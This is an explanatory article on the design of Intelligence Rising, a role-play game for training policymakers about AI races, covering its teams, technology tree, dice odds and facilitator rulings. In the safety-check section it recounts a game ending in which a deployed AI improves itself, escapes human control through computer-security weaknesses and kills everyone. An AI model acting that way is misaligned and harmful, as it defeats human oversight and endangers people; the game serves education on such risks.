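# Intelligence Rising: how the AI futures role-play game is designed

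## What the game is and whom the players represent

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about the development of artificial intelligence. Small teams act as the leaders of governments and technology companies. In a single session, they steer a simulated world through about a decade in which AI becomes far more powerful. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities began designing the game in 2017. They run it as a workshop for groups including AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses.

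Players sit around a table or join a video call. Each team decides what its government or company will do over the next two years and bargains with the other teams. A facilitator, also called the game master, then decides the results of everyone's actions, tells the players how the world has changed, and starts the next round. Exercises often span ten to fourteen simulated years, or five to seven rounds, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Cambridge institute where much of the design work took place. The page says a game usually takes about four hours and has four to twelve players. *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (Axios, March 2025) gives four to five hours, or about three for an abridged game. A debrief follows the game. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an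 early version in which players used the debrief to learn what had happened in secret, judge how well their role had done by its own goals, and record any disagreement with the facilitator's decisions.

### Purpose

Avin and colleagues define a role-play game as one in which people assume roles and act out a situation realistically to predict what might follow from particular strategies. Armies have trained this way, using wargames, since the late eighteenth century. The argument for using the method on AI is that the outcome depends on several powerful actors reacting to one another, that nobody can list all the moves open to them, and that the changes may be too large to predict from the past.

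Some experimental evidence supports the method. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices were very bad at forecasting decisions in conflicts when they only imagined themselves in another person's position. Groups who played the roles and interacted with each other came much closer to the actual decisions. Those researchers could compare the forecasts with real decisions, which nobody can yet do for a game about AI in the 2030s.

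In 2020, the designers intended the game both to train AI developers and policy professionals for social and ethical problems they might later face, and to explore which technologies might arrive, who might deploy them, and how governments might respond. Training has since become the main purpose. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) call the game a tabletop exercise "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes", and they want it to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from AI. A tabletop exercise takes more preparation than a decision game, in which participants spend an hour or two answering questions about a prompt, but much less than a full-scale wargame, which can take a year to plan and a week to play. One facilitator can often run a tabletop exercise alone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues still think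 Intelligence Rising is useful for exploration, because players may attempt almost any action they can describe.

The most advanced technology in the game is radically transformative AI, or RTAI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use the term for AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They distinguish it from "transformative" AI, which would matter about as much as electricity did, and which they thought the generative AI of 2024 was beginning to resemble. CSER's definition also requires the change to be practically irreversible and to affect most important aspects of life. One of the workshop's aims is to make RTAI feel plausible to people who work on policy.

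### From a freeform exercise to fixed rules

In July 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, visited the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and tried an AI strategy exercise with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page. It had three players and, CSER reports, "did not end well". Over the next two years Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed the idea through freeform games. Players chose their own roles, or agreed on them with the facilitator, and could try anything they could think of in the time available. Sometimes the facilitator met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to develop the role and find out which strategic questions interested them.

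These games varied in most respects, but each ran for four to eight turns, with each turn covering one or two years. In one Cambridge game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income keeping the population mostly content, and China about to send the first 10,000 citizens to a small city on Mars. Artificial general intelligence had reportedly arrived, and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

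The designers had run more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each, by the time they published their 2020 paper. The freedom in these games let them cover a lot of ground, but patterns were hard to see because no two games shared a starting point. Results also depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of how the world works.

A larger group therefore met at FHI in September 2019 for a five-day design sprint, which produced the first tabletop version with a full set of rules. Avin had meanwhile surveyed the ways people study the future of AI, from novels to expert polls. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a later reprint of that survey, Avin (2024) writes that its finding in favour of role-plays led directly to Intelligence Rising.

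The sprint fixed the number of teams at four, with two representing states and two representing multinational technology companies. It limited each team to two open-ended policy actions a turn, so that players had to ration their attention. It also gave each team numerical resources and laid out AI research as a technology tree, a map of which advances depend on which. CSER gives three reasons for codifying the game this way: sessions became more consistent, a wider range of people could take part fully, and facilitators needed less expertise. An early Intelligence Rising website advertised for test players and offered to match them with others at their level of knowledge.

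A second sprint at FHI followed in February 2020. Then the pandemic forced the designers to build an online version, which they began testing that April, mainly on Google Slides and Discord. During these two rounds of redesign, they also simplified the technology tree and added formal conditions for teams to win and conditions under which everybody lost. They wrote a set of "concerns", harmful consequences of AI applications that players could try to reduce. CSER says the changes from this period were meant to keep the game focused on its main objectives and make sessions easier to evaluate.

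In-person games resumed in 2022, and players used laptops or phones to open the online materials. The facilitators preferred this format. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people in the same room were less distracted by email and often more inventive. The facilitator could also follow the whole story more easily than across parallel video calls and private messages. They add that the format did not directly affect the narratives that emerged.

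The core rules of the online version remained stable across the games that the 2025 paper covers, which ran from September 2020 to July 2024. One large addition came in 2023, a "policy tree" based on newer research into how to govern the most advanced AI. The paper excludes games that used the tree and does not describe its contents.

Intelligence Rising is a family of games. CSER counts five versions: an online role-play, a tabletop role-play, an educational board game, a freeform role-play for large groups, and a second freeform role-play for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. A rule from one version may not apply to the others.

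A British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, now runs the game. The charity registered in November 2022 (Open Charities, *Technology Strategy Roleplay*) and took over the game's materials and intellectual property in 2024. It was due to present a different game, Science 2030, with Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency at a session in June 2026, according to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026).

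### The teams and what they hold

The structured game in the 2020 paper has eight characters, two in each of four organisations. The United States team has the president and the secretary of defense, and the Chinese team has the president and the minister of national defence. The other two organisations are Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Tencent, the Chinese internet and video games company. Each has a chief executive and a head of its AI lab. Players receive one sheet about their organisation and another about their character.

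These roles fit the questions the designers wanted to explore. One was how relations between the two leading AI powers shape the technology. Another was how states decide on military uses of AI, which the defence chiefs can debate. The designers also wanted to see how companies weigh risky basic research against products that earn money sooner, and a chief executive and a lab head may well disagree about that. Avin and colleagues saw some alliances form across team lines, between individual roles in different organisations, such as the heads of AI labs.

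Every structured roster since then has included the two governments, but the companies have changed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. They picked Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In March 2025, Axios described four teams, typically the American and Chinese governments plus companies like OpenAI or DeepSeek. Bigger groups could add Google or another firm. It is unclear from these accounts which companies a session in late 2026 would include. Later games also tie players less closely to single characters. A team is usually two or three people, who represent a leader and that leader's advisers or executives.

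Every team has three "powers", a budget and some AI talent. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of slides for players, gives the clearest explanation of what these do. The slides list conditions for winning, so they must date from the 2020 redesign or later.

- **Hard power** is for military action against other actors.
- **Soft power** shapes narratives and world events, helps to pass legislation and attracts researchers.
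- **Cyber power** lets a team hack others and defend itself against their attacks.
- **Budget** pays for researchers and for building up the three powers.
- **AI talent** is the team's research capacity, and the team must assign all of it every turn.

Companies have the same attributes as states, so Alphabet can mount a cyber operation and China can try to recruit researchers. The values of these attributes change during play. Neither the slides nor the two papers give each team's starting values, so outsiders can't easily tell how large a lead the designers gave teams in areas such as the American military or Alphabet's lab.

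The meaning of AI talent has changed the most. In 2020 it meant researchers, and the designers deliberately made it scarce because competition for it pushes players towards more creative moves. Later versions often call it AI R&D capacity and include data and computing power in it. Players pursue it in ways that suit their roles. In examples from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, an Alphabet team opens research hubs in Europe and Africa, an American government issues more visas to AI researchers, a Chinese government invests in chip manufacturing, and a Tencent team runs recruitment drives through its video games. Computing power became so contentious that the designers eventually wrote a separate mechanism for it, at a participant's request.

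### Why there are so few actors

The freeform games had a much wider cast. Players took the parts of diplomats, health officials, weapons makers, academics, advocacy groups and the United Nations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the designers narrowed the cast because actors with neither advanced AI research of their own nor the authority to govern it had few moves and tended not to affect the outcome significantly. They think the real world may work similarly, since a handful of companies and the states that govern them hold most of the power over how AI develops.

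That is a reasonable basis for a four-hour game, where a player with nothing to do learns little, but it is weaker as evidence about the world. In the freeform games the facilitator decided what each action achieved, so a facilitator who believed that campaigners or small states could not move the great powers would have produced the same result. Choosing teams by whether they have a lab or govern one also leaves out others who matter for different reasons. Taiwan, for example, is not a standard team, although it makes many of the chips that AI depends on and computing power was the leading factor in China's actions towards it in around a third of the later games.

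Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who designed the game, acknowledge that it follows big firms, while small start-ups have been building the most innovative AI and the best-performing products. Start-ups enter the game only as shock events and play no part in the larger story. The designers also found it difficult to model companies that release their models openly, such as Mistral AI and Meta. The roster in Axios partly makes up for this by giving seats to OpenAI and to DeepSeek, which publishes its models for anyone to download. But a game with four or five teams still can't show what happens when thousands of people have a capable model at once.

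No player represents people without power. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the perspective of powerful actors over that of "actors with marginalized standpoints", and note that other role-plays have built empathy by taking marginalized perspectives. In Intelligence Rising, workers who lose their jobs to automation appear as an unemployment figure or as unrest that a government has to handle. The unofficial, player-made variant in *AGI development role playing game* adds a team for the "AI Alignment Community", the researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. For the official game, Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that a full-scale wargame with many more actors would be prudent where someone can afford it, though they suspect the extra actors might make only a marginal difference.

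### How well players portray their roles

Because the cast is small, each player's portrayal matters a lot. In the freeform games, the designers told players to pursue their role's goals within real-world constraints, but not to be too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. To follow that advice, players needed some idea of what the real person would do, and many lacked one. Avin and colleagues found that most players knew roughly what an American president cares about and can do, but not what the head of a technology company or an AI lab does day to day.

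Players' knowledge has improved since. At least 39 of the 43 games in the 2025 paper included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance. The facilitators saw players grow more confident in their roles over the years, but doubt that this confidence means accuracy. Their players came mainly from Europe and the United States and were much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese officials or executives. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, seven took place in the United States, and eight were fully remote. Singapore was the only location in Asia.

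The portrayal of China in these games therefore largely reflects Western ideas about the country. One of the more surprising observations in Gruetzemacher and colleagues is that players portray the Chinese government as at least as diligent about AI safety as the American one. This is decent evidence of such players' expectations, but much weaker evidence of how the Chinese government would act.

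Players also struggle with familiar roles. The game holds an American election every two turns, decided by a dice roll that is adjusted for events such as unrest or a weak economy. If the presidency changes party, the same players must immediately play the new president. The facilitators report that even US citizens were not adept at this, and that portrayals of a new Republican president varied widely from game to game. The authors take that variation as a sign of how uncertain a real Republican president's behavior would be. It could just as well come from players improvising a politician they do not understand, and the facilitators' observations can't show which explanation is right.

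## A turn of play and the technology tree

A turn covers two simulated years and takes about half an hour. The facilitator first describes the state of the world to everyone; from the second round on, this includes the results of the teams' last moves. Each team then goes to its "headquarters" to agree on a strategy, and teams negotiate with one another. By the end of this planning time, each team must choose two policy actions and assign all of its AI talent to projects. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, players have ten minutes for this in the first round, and a game is meant to last four to six rounds.

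All teams commit to their moves before they learn what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves the moves together. This makes it risky to rely on promises. A Tencent team can agree during negotiations to stay out of some area of research, but the American team has to settle its own moves before it finds out whether Tencent kept its word. A team also can't hold back a policy action to answer a rival's move, so it has to wait until the next turn to respond, two years later in the game.

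### Policy actions and secrecy

A policy action can be almost anything a government or company might do. Players in the freeform games taxed or broke up technology companies, lobbied governments, and interfered with the supply of AI hardware. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China to slow Chinese AI development. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

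Each team can take only two actions a turn, which creates what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call an "attention economy". An American team might want to restrict chip exports, respond to a disinformation scandal, fund safety research and win the next election, but it can attempt only two of these. In the turns before a presidential election, some American teams use their actions only to keep their party in power. The limit also helps the facilitator, who has to judge eight open-ended moves a turn in a four-team game instead of dozens.

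The limit is only partly realistic as a model of government. A president has limited attention, but a real administration has departments that can work on export controls and safety research at the same time. When a government team neglects a problem, the rule may be as much the cause as the players' priorities.

According to the slides, a team can keep at most one of its two policy actions secret each turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't mention this limit in their description of the first tabletop version. They say teams could keep either policy actions or research assignments secret, and the facilitator resolved the secret moves privately.

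This lets a team act differently in public and in private. In one example from the paper, Microsoft signs a treaty that bans frontier AI research until all the safety research is complete, then continues its frontier research in secret. Teams can often build up cyber power unnoticed, but an increase in hard power is inevitably public.

Teams can do their research publicly or in secret. Once a team releases a breakthrough, other teams can build on it. Keeping it secret preserves the team's lead, but only if rivals fail to steal it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a secret Tencent project to build RTAI, which the American government attacks in a joint cyber operation with Microsoft. They list the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) or secret algorithms among the most common events in their games. The victims often realized only late in the game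 that they had failed to protect their work.

### The tree in the 2020 game

Policy actions are open-ended, but AI research follows a technology tree. In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, each box in the tree represents a technology. Players move from left to right and must make progress on earlier technologies before they can work on later ones.

Once a team has a technology, it can also build the products and capabilities that depend on it. A team therefore has to divide its talent between research, which opens up more of the tree, and development, which builds those products and capabilities. A product card lists the technology the product requires and its effect on the game's numbers. The team rolls one die for each unit of talent it puts into a project, so concentrating talent improves the odds on that project but leaves less for others.

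The number of options grew quickly as teams advanced, and Avin and colleagues found that it could overwhelm players. Some chose at random, while others quickly settled for an option that seemed good enough or pursued one distant technology. The designers thought this was partly an artefact of the rules. They also suspected that it reflected a real problem, since decision-makers could face just as many options if AI speeds up AI research. That is plausible, but a player with a few minutes and an unfamiliar sheet of boxes is in a much worse position to choose than a laboratory with hundreds of researchers.

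Other players worked around the tree by proposing products that weren't on it or founding new organisations. In almost all games, players kept pursuing more advanced technologies with every resource they could spare, even when they did not know what the advances would be worth or earlier ones had proved destabilizing. The tree may encourage this by showing players that there is always a more advanced technology to pursue. Players also cannot simply stop, because they must assign all their talent, although they can direct it to products or safety instead.

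### Two lanes, four levels and two end points

After running the tabletop version, the designers simplified the tree from a page of boxes into two "lanes", each rising through a series of levels. One lane covers language and world-modelling, meaning an AI system's ability to represent how the world works and predict what will happen. The other covers reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error to earn a reward, in increasingly complex environments.

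The tree has four levels. Basic research at level four leads to two possible systems, and the game counts both as RTAI:

- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. In the game it has a narrower meaning, an agent that pursues goals.
- **Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS)** is an idea from the researcher Eric Drexler. Many specialised systems, each doing a bounded job, together provide the full range of abilities that people expect from AGI, without a single agent in charge.

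Because the game includes CAIS, players don't have to assume that the most advanced AI will be a single artificial mind with its own aims. But everyone still loses if a team develops either system with insufficient safety measures. The published rules don't make clear whether each lane leads to a different end point, or whether a team needs to advance in both lanes to reach either one.

Long before level four, the technology tree includes capabilities that teams can use against each other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, autonomous cyber weapons and autonomous weapon systems. An American government team that wants autonomous weapons often asks a technology company to develop them, because the company has more research capacity. The request can start an argument within the company team. Some companies refuse, but in quite a few games they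 agree in exchange for government resources.

### Safety technologies and concerns

The tree also includes safety technologies, which teams develop with talent they could otherwise use for products or faster progress. Companies sometimes coordinate this work or set up a joint safety organisation with a government. More often, companies approaching RTAI put most of their capacity into basic research and then hurry to develop the safety technologies they have missed. The designers have not published a list of these technologies or how much talent each one requires.

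Concerns are the other addition to the tree. The 2020 game tracked the harmful side effects of AI through a single number, "world chaos", which covered everything from unrest to the risk of AI hype distracting governments from climate change. The online version lists specific harms. Players tend to worry about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first couple of turns, and their attention usually shifts to catastrophic risks later.

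Concerns and the two-action limit together put governments at a disadvantage. As companies climb the tree, they can release more products and more powerful ones, which create new concerns, but a government still has two policy actions in the fifth round, as it did in the first. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that some government players are still dealing with misinformation while companies automate jobs on a large scale or pursue RTAI.

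The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and leave states to deal with the consequences unless governments regulated early or invested in foresight. Their observation that governments usually fall behind is therefore weak evidence about real governments. It is more informative that players who know a lot about AI policy, and who could use an action to slow companies down, rarely do so in time.

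### A worked example with three cards

The slides for players show three cards from level one of the language lane:

- **General Language Model** is a "paper", meaning a research result, and adds 1 to AI talent.
- **Prompt Continuation** is a product and adds 1 to the budget.
- **Automated Propaganda** is a capability and adds 1 to soft power.

Suppose an Alphabet team starts with four units of talent (an invented number). In the first turn it assigns all four to General Language Model and succeeds. It now has five units of talent, and the related product and capability are available.

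If the 2020 rule of one die per unit still applies, a team that gains a unit of talent rolls one more die in every remaining turn. In a five-round game, a unit gained in the first round adds four dice in total, while one gained in the fourth round adds only one. The extra dice also make it easier to win the next research card, which may add more talent, so the benefits of early research compound. Players seem to understand this well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues find that technology companies favour projects that increase their research capacity, either directly or by making the company more attractive to researchers.

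In the second turn, the team could put all five units into level-two research. But if it spent heavily on recruitment in the first turn and has little money left, Prompt Continuation looks better. The team can use the money from the product to hire researchers. This route to more talent is slower, because the team has to develop the product and then use one of its scarce policy actions to spend the money. But it lets the team choose what to buy, whereas General Language Model only adds talent.

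Automated Propaganda would appeal more to a team that needs soft power, such as a government trying to pass a law. It is also the most likely of the three cards to cause trouble. A disinformation concern would be a natural consequence, although the slides don't show which concerns belong to which cards.

### The policy tree

In 2023, the designers added a "policy tree". Its name suggests a set of predefined policies, some of which depend on others, as later technologies depend on earlier ones. There is no public information on whether adopting a policy uses up a policy action.

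Such a tree would help players on government teams, who often struggled in earlier games to think of inventive regulations. They could start from ideas that researchers had already worked out, though they might also stop looking for ideas that weren't on the tree. Comparing games with and without the tree could help show whether government teams fall behind because they lack ideas or because they lack time.

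### How fast the game assumes AI will progress

A game that spans about a decade can only reach RTAI if progress is fast. The designers chose a pace faster than their own median estimates, partly because they wanted players to come away thinking that progress might be quicker than they had expected. A short timeline also kept the politics familiar, since nobody can realistically play the president of the United States in 2100. Avin and colleagues add that dramatic change makes the game more engaging, and that decision-makers would need to prepare if transformative AI were only decades away. They acknowledged that experts disagreed widely about timelines, and in every debrief they told players that the game was biased towards fast progress.

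By 2024 the designers had changed their view of that bias. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the sped-up pace turned out "surprisingly more accurate" than expected, and that the 2020 tree had been a reasonable model of AI progress up to 2024. They had not anticipated ChatGPT itself, but they had modelled a general boom in AI products and apps.

The designers were assessing their own work, and they do not state their median estimates or compare the tree with real events card by card. Outside evidence supports them on speed. In a 2022 forecasting tournament they cite, experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI's performance on all the benchmark questions that came due in 2024 or 2025. But if most forecasts were too slow, almost any game that deliberately went faster would have been more accurate. The result supports the choice of a fast pace much more than the particular tree.

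By then the tree was becoming outdated. Because the core rules had stayed the same, players in 2024 may still have begun by inventing a general language model, a technology many of them already used at work. In March 2025 Axios reported that AI was changing too fast for the game's makers to keep up.

The separate lanes are now more outdated than the pace. In 2020, language models and systems that learned to play games by reinforcement learning were largely different lines of research. OpenAI had already combined them in ChatGPT, a language model it trained further with reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its answers. As of late 2026, the leading AI agents are language models that developers have trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems and use software. A team that advanced far in one lane while ignoring the other would be following a path that real companies have abandoned.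 The distinction between the two end points is also less clear, since a company can deploy one general model as thousands of agents that each do a specialised job.

The game's pace is harder to check against real progress up to late 2026 because the cards for levels two and three are not public, but the timetable for level four allows a rough test. A game that opened in 2020 and ran for four to six rounds would end between 2028 and 2032, often with RTAI arriving in the last turn. As of December 2026, AI has not transformed society as the industrial revolution did, but the game's schedule leaves another two to six years for that to happen.

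In the game, a product card changes a team's budget as soon as the team completes it, but real businesses take years to reorganize around a new tool. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect such a lag with AI. They point out that the spreadsheet dates from the early 1980s but took decades of engineering to become the tool people use today.

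## How facilitators decide what happens

Technology cards have fixed effects, but the facilitator decides what each policy action does. In the freeform version, facilitators relied almost entirely on their own judgement, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. Avin and colleagues followed research on AI and AI strategy to keep that judgement well informed.

CSER reports that the designers later wrote rules for resolving actions and generating random events, and then simplified how facilitators handle unusual moves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the online version still required "significant on-the-spot judgement". The facilitators' full rules are not public.

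### From a submitted move to a result

In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the Chinese government launches a secret cyber operation to break into Alphabet, monitor its AI research and copy the results. The designers have not published a checklist for ruling on such a move, but from what they describe of the game, the facilitator has to decide several things before anyone rolls a die.

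China can steal Alphabet's research only if Alphabet has done some worth stealing. The operation must also use one of China's powers. Hacking uses cyber power, while bribing Alphabet's employees for the same secrets would use soft or hard power. The facilitator must then consider who might resist. Alphabet can defend itself with its own cyber power, and it may have agreed with the American government to pool their defences. Finally, the facilitator needs to know how many dice to roll. Even when a pooled defence matches the attacker's strength, the dice can still favour the attack.

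After the dice roll determines whether an operation succeeds, the facilitator decides and narrates the consequences. A successful operation could give China one useful algorithm or a complete RTAI project. A failed one could go unnoticed or start an international crisis. These consequences can matter more to the players than whether the operation succeeded.

### Dice and their odds

Under the rule in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 is a success. Each die has a one-in-three chance of success, so the chance of at least one success with n dice is 1 − (2/3)^n. The public rules don't specify whether one success is enough, so this table also gives the odds for an action that needs two successes.

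| Dice rolled | At least one success | At least two successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
| 5 | 87% | 54% |

Each unit of AI talent was worth one die in the 2020 game, so the best way to use talent would depend on how many successes a project needed. Suppose a company has five units and wants two projects equally. If each project needs one success, the company should split its talent three and two, which gives it a 70% chance at one project and a 56% chance at the other. Putting all five units into one project would raise the chance of success to only 87%. If each project needs two successes, the same split gives chances of only 26% and 11%, and the company would do better to put all five units into one project for a 54% chance.

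For policy actions, it isn't public how a team's power score becomes a number of dice. If the facilitator chooses the number, the odds can reflect the facilitator's beliefs. One facilitator might find a plan far-fetched and allow a single die, while another finds it reasonable and allows three. If one success is enough, the second facilitator has more than doubled the odds. Dice are still an improvement on pure narration, because they stop facilitators from simply picking the outcome they expect and sometimes let a move succeed that the facilitator thought would fail.

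Fixed cards leave the facilitator less discretion. A team that completes General Language Model gains a unit of talent regardless of the facilitator's opinion of language models. But the cards cover only research and its results, and most decisions in the game are policy actions. The designers also wrote the cards themselves, and TIME observes that their view that AI will soon be extremely powerful and is highly likely to be dangerous is "baked into the game's rules". A facilitator who followed those rules exactly would still pass that view on to the players.

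### Secret moves

The facilitator resolves secret moves privately. In the freeform games, players learned the results directly or through the description of the world at the start of the next turn. For example, if Microsoft secretly breaks a research treaty, the facilitator judges whether the research succeeds and whether anyone outside the company notices.

Facilitators have more freedom with secret moves than with public ones, because the other teams can't dispute a ruling on something they don't know about, such as a hacking operation. When China announces a blockade, the other teams can complain that the ruling was too generous.

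The player-made variant in *AGI development role playing game* relies even more on this kind of private judgement. Each group may give the game makers one private action a round. The game makers combine these with the public moves and some events they invent to write five to eight scenarios for the next round, and can take an extra five to ten minutes to do so. Revealing the secrets at the end is optional here, whereas Avin and colleagues describe it as part of every debrief.

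### Nationalisation and elections

Some moves need extra rolls. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of an American government team trying to nationalise an AI company. The facilitator might require an "internal stability" check, which represents opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power, which represents the company's challenge in court.

The designers don't explain how the contest works. In many role-play games, both sides roll and the side with more successes wins. Under that rule, if each side had three dice and ties went to the company, the government would win about 33% of the time. If nobody opposed the government and one success was enough, it would have a 70% chance with three dice.

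Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe no comparable check for China. In one of their examples, China nationalises Baidu and gains a decisive advantage in cyber power. Treating the two countries differently is reasonable, because an American president faces Congress and the courts. But the games aren't independent evidence that nationalisation is harder in the United States, since the facilitators' own rulings made it harder. Facilitators also differed in how they handled nationalisation attempts.

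An American election takes place every two turns, so a five-round game has two. The facilitator considers unrest, the economy, and foreign attempts to interfere. For example, a Chinese team could spend a policy action on interference, and the facilitator would decide how much it changed the odds. AI was the deciding election issue in only a few games, and only near the end.

Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions in the game are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. An election roll can therefore change the course of the whole game, and the facilitator's judgement of the situation affects its odds. The designers describe a roll only for the presidency. They describe none for midterm elections, which can change control of Congress, even though the game represents Congress in the nationalisation check.

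### Companies nobody plays

A facilitator can introduce a research breakthrough as a public discovery by someone outside the teams, which every team can then build on. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention this as one way several companies can end up pursuing RTAI at once.

Because discoveries can also come from outside the companies in the game, those companies can't stop AI progress just by agreeing among themselves to stop. Real companies would have the same problem with competitors who hadn't signed the agreement. An outside breakthrough in the third round can ruin a treaty that would have survived the same news in the sixth. CSER mentions a mechanism for random events, but the public accounts don't explain when an outside discovery comes from that mechanism and when the facilitator chooses to introduce one.

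### The defection check

A team may sign a treaty without meaning to keep it, so the game has an optional rule called the defection check. After the teams agree on an AI treaty, the facilitator asks each of them in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. The facilitator also indicates how easy cheating would be, based on how much effort the teams put into ways to check that everyone is complying.

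The rule gives players a practical reason to work on inspections as well as promises. It also makes the treaty depend on every team's choice, whereas a facilitator might otherwise assume that signatories comply unless they announce a secret action. But the question may encourage cheating, because the facilitator presents it as one of two options and estimates how hard it would be, even to players who had not thought of it. At least one team usually defects. The designers could find out how much the question contributes by comparing these games with others in which players had to think of cheating themselves.

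### Global stability

Global stability starts at 7 out of 10. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that it often drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because nobody has dealt with the harms from AI products or because the United States and China have acted against each other. At that rate, about one point a turn, a six-round game would end close to zero, the level at which everyone loses.

The predecessor of this score in the 2020 game was "world chaos". Players can act on the later score more easily because they can see how close they are to a shared defeat and try to reduce particular concerns before they reach it.

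The designers have not published how many stability points each event removes. In one of their examples, China blocks Taiwan's chip exports and the United States responds. The conflict stays contained, but stability still falls. Early in a game, it makes little difference whether a facilitator deducts one point or two for such an event. When stability is at 2, that choice determines whether the game continues. The facilitator's discretion therefore matters most late in the game, when the teams are also most likely to be attacking one another.

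A score may fall because players govern AI badly, or because the facilitators deduct points readily and restore them slowly. Outsiders can't tell which without the scoring rules.

### The safety check

Once a team has built an RTAI system, the facilitator usually asks whether the team wants to delay deployment because of safety concerns. If the team deploys it, a roll decides whether the system is safe. Each team that deploys RTAI rolls separately, and a single unsafe system spoils the outcome for everyone.

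This makes several deployments riskier than one. Suppose two teams each deploy a system with an 80% chance of being safe (an invented figure). If the rolls are independent, the chance that both systems are safe is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. With three systems, the chance that all are safe is about 51%.

The actual odds of a system being safe are unpublished, as is the amount by which each safety technology improves them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed in how they decided an advanced system's safety. These differences compound when several teams deploy. If one facilitator gives each of two systems an 80% chance of being safe and another gives each 60%, the same player choices lead to a safe ending 64% of the time with the first facilitator and 36% with the second.

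Separate rolls make sense for companies that developed their systems independently, but less so when one team has stolen the other's work, which can happen as the facilitator resolves the final turn. Two copies of one system would share many flaws, so they would tend to be safe or unsafe together. In the invented example, the chance that both are safe would then be closer to 80% than to 64%. But the thieves might lack the original team's safety techniques or the time to apply them, so a facilitator could reasonably give the copy worse odds.

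Earlier events affect the check too. A war can destroy data centres and safety research, which makes a safe deployment less likely. Cooperation helps, but it doesn't remove the risk. Even when the teams agree to slow down until they can verify safety with very high confidence, and nobody tries to cheat, the facilitator typically still rolls dice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that everyone should find it unacceptable to leave humanity's survival to dice in the real world.

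The roll determines only whether a system is safe, and the facilitator decides what an unsafe system does. At the session TIME attended in Paris, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. In the ending that followed, the model improved itself, escaped human control through weaknesses in computer security, and killed everyone with new nanotechnology. A different facilitator could have narrated an expensive accident that governments contained.

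### How much depends on the facilitator

Three people facilitated the 43 games in the 2025 paper, sometimes together. Avin ran 20, Fox ran 19 and Gruetzemacher ran 15. All three also helped design the game and write the paper. If they believe races end badly, they could have put that belief into the rules, applied it in their rulings and then reported it as a pattern in the games.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues raise most of this objection themselves. They warn that the facilitators push the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They add that the three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that existing facilitators recruit new ones through their professional networks. The three have doctorates in the history and philosophy of science, computer science and management information systems, but none has one in international relations,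 although they regularly have to rule on blockades and treaties during the game.

Facilitators can also influence players before any roll. In Paris, Gruetzemacher saw that no team had put anything into safety research that turn. He told the players that an AI catastrophe was a matter of when rather than if, provided they avoided all-out war, and that the world might stand a chance if they worked together. TIME reports that he aimed to communicate urgency, not to model the future perfectly. A warning like this suits a training exercise but would be a problem in an experiment, because players who then cooperated might only be following the facilitator's advice. The Paris players kept racing anyway, so his warning can't explain that result, although the rules and the way he presented the scenario still could.

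The three facilitators learned from each other, which helps protect against any one facilitator's quirks. After each game, the designers encouraged the facilitator to fill in a form covering the main events, any changes to the format and how strongly each of eleven themes had appeared. They received forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and facilitators rarely read one another's. The facilitators also shared lessons more generally and made small changes to the rules. Learning from each other can correct one person's odd ruling, but it can't correct a belief that all three share, and it may spread one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that the exchange makes their reflections less independent. As they describe it, the form doesn't include a question about the odds behind each ruling, which someone would need in order to compare facilitators.

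The debrief brings in people from outside this group. Once players know about the secret moves, they can dispute rulings that the facilitator made in private. Avin and colleagues consider this crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. It probably works best on questions about AI, since most groups include people who work in the field or are training to. Players are less likely to catch a mistake about Chinese politics when nobody in the room knows the subject well. Objections also come too late to change the game, and a doubtful ruling in the second round may already have shaped everything that followed.

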